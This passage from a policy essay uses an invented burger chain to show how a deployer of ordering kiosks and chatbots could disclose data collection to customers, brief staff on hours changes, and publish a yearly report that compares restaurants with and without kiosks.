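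Deployers should inform customers at the moment of choice. On a kiosk, the disclosure should be on the opening screen, because by the payment page the software has already logged what the customer looked at. On the phone, it should be in the first sentence, and in an app, it should appear when the app asks for the customer's location. Any personalised price should be explained beside it. Customers don't need the chain's staffing plans when ordering, so those belong in the briefing and the yearly report.

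### One chain, worked through

Larkfield is an invented burger chain with 200 restaurants. It plans to put kiosks in 100 of them and, a year later, in the rest. Its opening screen carries this notice, which is exactly 40 words long:

> This screen records items you look at, even if you don't buy them. We delete that record after 30 days. Entering a phone number links the record to you. You can order from a person at the counter for the same price.

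The notice doesn't mention that Larkfield records purchases, because customers already assume that. Each sentence in it either tells the customer something she probably doesn't know or tells her how to avoid it. The phrase "at the same price" means that Larkfield can't charge extra for ordering at the counter. If Larkfield also sends personal offers through its app, it needs a separate line beside each offer, such as: "We based this $6 offer on your past orders, because you've been ordering less. Customers paid $7 on average last month."

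The crew of each restaurant get a briefing at least 60 days before installation:

> On 1 March we plan to install two kiosks here. We want shorter lunchtime queues and fewer hours spent taking orders. We expect counter hours to fall from 210 to 180 a week and kitchen hours to rise from 262 to 277, so the total falls by 15. We won't dismiss anyone or cut contracted hours because of the kiosks before 1 September, but we may not replace people who leave. One person will always work the counter. The kiosks record customers' taps. We won't use them to assess you, and we'll give you 60 days' notice if that changes. Your manager and your union representative have the full hours budget. If you send us questions or objections by 31 January, we'll answer in writing before we install anything.

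The sentence about people who leave is probably the most important, though a nervous head office would cut it. The crew also get the planned hours, so they can check later whether the promise was kept.

A year after installation Larkfield publishes one page. All the figures are invented, and those in the table are averages per restaurant.

| | 100 restaurants with kiosks, year before → year after | 100 without | Difference |
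|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff hours per 1,000 orders | 118 → 110 | 117 → 112 | −3 |
| Orders a week | 4,000 → 4,100 | 4,000 → 4,000 | +100 |
| Paid staff hours a week | 472 → 451 | 468 → 448 | −1 |
| Median time from arriving to paying | 3 min 10 s → 2 min 30 s | 3 min 10 s → 3 min | −30 s |
| Staff who say there are "always" too few people | 22% → 26% | 23% → 24% | +3 points |

> Our chatbot answered 60,000 customers, and 62% of them never reached an employee (the containment rate). We asked 1,000 randomly chosen customers a week later whether the chatbot had solved their problem, and 41% said yes (the resolution rate). Customers who asked for a person waited a median of 4 minutes.

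| Data | How long we keep it | Who else receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and payments | 7 years, for tax | Payment company |
| Items looked at but not bought | 30 days | Kiosk vendor, which deletes them on the same day we do |
| Phone location during a mobile order | Until the customer collects the food | Nobody |
| Chatbot conversations | 1 year | Chatbot vendor, which may not train on them |

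The column on the right is a difference-in-differences estimate. Restaurants with kiosks used 8 fewer staff hours per 1,000 orders than the year before. Hours also fell by 5 at restaurants that didn't have kiosks yet, because Larkfield had shortened its menu everywhere, so the kiosks account for 3 of the 8 hours. A union that saw only the restaurants with kiosks might blame the kiosks for all 8.

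The comparison also protects staff. Suppose Larkfield had introduced a more complicated menu that added 5 hours at every restaurant. Hours at restaurants with kiosks would have risen from 118 to 120, and the company could truthfully have announced that hours rose after it installed kiosks. The comparison would still show that the kiosks had removed 3 hours.

It works best if Larkfield draws lots to decide which restaurants go first, so that the first group isn't unusually busy or short of cashiers. If customers could easily walk from one restaurant to another, it should draw lots by town instead.

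Even with 100 restaurants in each group, the results are somewhat uncertain. Suppose the margin of error on the 3 hours is 2 hours either way. The kiosks would then have saved between 1 and 5 hours per 1,000 orders, and the effect on weekly hours would be too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison ends once the remaining restaurants get kiosks. One year may be too short if jobs disappear slowly as people leave, so Larkfield could keep 50 restaurants without kiosks for a second year, which would widen the margin only to about 2.4 hours.

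A deployer should report both hours per order and total hours per restaurant. Kiosks cut the hours needed per order, which is the figure a shareholder wants, but total hours per restaurant barely changed because the restaurants sold more. The crew handled the extra orders in about the same total time, which could explain why more employees felt short-staffed. The question about having enough people comes from the survey in *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, so Larkfield could compare itself with other chains. Employees should send their answers to an outside firm, because few will tell a manager that the shift is always short-staffed.

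The median order time can also miss customers who struggle. If most customers take a minute at the screen and one in ten takes four, the median is still about a minute. Larkfield could add the time exceeded by the slowest tenth of customers, which would also show whether a chair or a simpler menu had helped.

Reporting both the chatbot's containment rate and its resolution rate shows how many customers gave up. Larkfield's containment rate is 21 points higher than its resolution rate of 41%, so about 12,600 people left the chatbot without a solution or a transfer to a person. Asking customers a week later whether their problem was solved costs more than counting those who didn't come back, but that count would include people who gave up as if they had been helped. With 1,000 answers, the 41% is accurate to about 3 points.

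### Objections

Companies can fairly say that some of this information is secret. At $18 an hour, 118 hours per 1,000 orders means $2.12 in wages per order, which a rival would like to know. Larkfield could instead publish an index that starts at 100 for both groups and ends at 93 with kiosks and 96 without, which would show the effect without revealing the cost. The Walmart proposal allowed the company to leave out confidential and proprietary information, according to PRI's *Workforce Implications of Adoption of AI & Automation at Walmart, Inc*. That exemption is reasonable for a pricing formula or a vendor's fee, but how long a company keeps customers' data is rarely a trade secret. A company could stretch the exemption to cover every figure, so its report should list what it omits.

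Notice fatigue is a stronger objection, since customers who meet a warning on every screen will stop reading them. A word limit helps because adding a sentence means removing another. The FTC's three disclosures beside every personalised price could still clutter a menu. But a chain that charges everyone the same doesn't need them, which means much of the clutter would result from choosing to personalise prices. If retailers are right that they don't use personal data to raise prices, disclosing the average price paid would also be an easy way to prove it.

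The cause of a job loss is also often unclear. SB 951 leaves the employer to decide whether automation was a "substantial" cause, and an employer that doesn't want to send a notice headed "This notice is for a technology displacement" has a reason to decide that it wasn't. Larkfield avoids this problem by reporting hours, which it can count, and using the comparison to assess causes.

One company's figures can't show what is happening across an industry, particularly to people no company hires. In March 2026 a group of senators asked for federal employment surveys to add questions about AI, such as how many hires, job postings and layoffs relate directly to it (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). SB 951 also requires California's employment department to report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. Lawmakers could use that report to decide whether companies that permanently stop hiring for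 a job should have to announce it.

Small firms would struggle with most of the yearly report. A chain with 20 restaurants, ten of them with kiosks, would have a margin of error of more than 6 hours when estimating an effect of 3 hours, so publishing its estimate could mislead people. The $500 million threshold in California's AB 1609 exempts such firms. The yearly report could have a threshold too, perhaps a lower one, because a chain of 200 restaurants may well earn less than $500 million.

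A café with one kiosk could manage with the 40-word notice, a conversation with its three employees and somebody at the counter. Its owner can't inspect the kiosk's software and probably won't read the vendor's contract closely, so the vendor should supply a one-page sheet listing what the machine records, where the data goes and how to switch off each kind of recording. The vendor can use the same sheet for all its customers, and the owner can copy her notice from it.
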